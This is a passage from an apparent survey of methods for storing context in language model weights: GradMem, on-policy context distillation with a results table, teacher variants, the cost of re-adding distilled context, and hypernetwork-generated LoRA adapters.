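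The results on text were weaker. With GPT-2, GradMem gave exactly the right answer to 54.9% of questions about single sentences, compared with 42.6% for forward writing and 64.2% with the sentence in context. With fewer gradient steps, it scored only 38.1%. Training takes a lot of compute because the outer loop has to compute gradients through gradients, and writing a context takes more compute than reading it. The extra compute is easier to justify when many questions use the same context.

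### Distilling a context into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a context as it would with it. A copy of the model that has the context acts as the teacher, and the student has only the question. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and then minimise the average over tokens of

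$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $c$ is the context. Because the student practises on its own answers, it learns to correct mistakes that it actually makes.

In their experiments, the context consisted of lessons that a model had written after earlier attempts at similar problems. Ye and colleagues chose the most useful lessons using separate validation problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the score on a test of following instructions before and after distillation:

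| Task | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons distilled | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 81.3 → 80.8 |
| Frozen Lake, a navigation game | 6.3 | 31.4 | 38.3 | 67.3 → 66.7 |
| Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 | 82.8 → 82.4 |

The distilled models did better than models given the lessons in context, perhaps because distillation also gave them practice on many training problems. An older form of distillation, which trains on the teacher's answers, scored lower on all three tasks and reduced instruction following by up to 1.9 points. The damage to this one ability was small in both cases, but the training runs lasted only 50 steps.

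The teacher's extra information can take other forms. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026), the teacher is given the question with its correct answer. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the teacher is given the first part of a document, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for a later part without being given the first.

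*When Context Returns* (2026) found that distilling a context into a model and then putting it back in the prompt can lower accuracy. Training the model to give stable answers with or without the context reduced this harm by an average of 7.2 percentage points across 14 combinations of models and tasks. The repair company could have this problem if it distilled the manual and a mechanic then pasted a page of it into a question.

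Every new context also needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. Charakorn and colleagues avoid this by training a second network, across many documents, to generate a LoRA adapter from a document. The main model's weights stay fixed. Generating an adapter takes less than a second, and using it adds less than 50 MB of memory, however long the document is.

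The main drawback is lower accuracy. On a standard set of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in context. In a test of finding one four-digit number in a long text, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although that version of the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. But the adapter had to store only that one number, so the test doesn't show how much of a 100,000-token manual it could hold.
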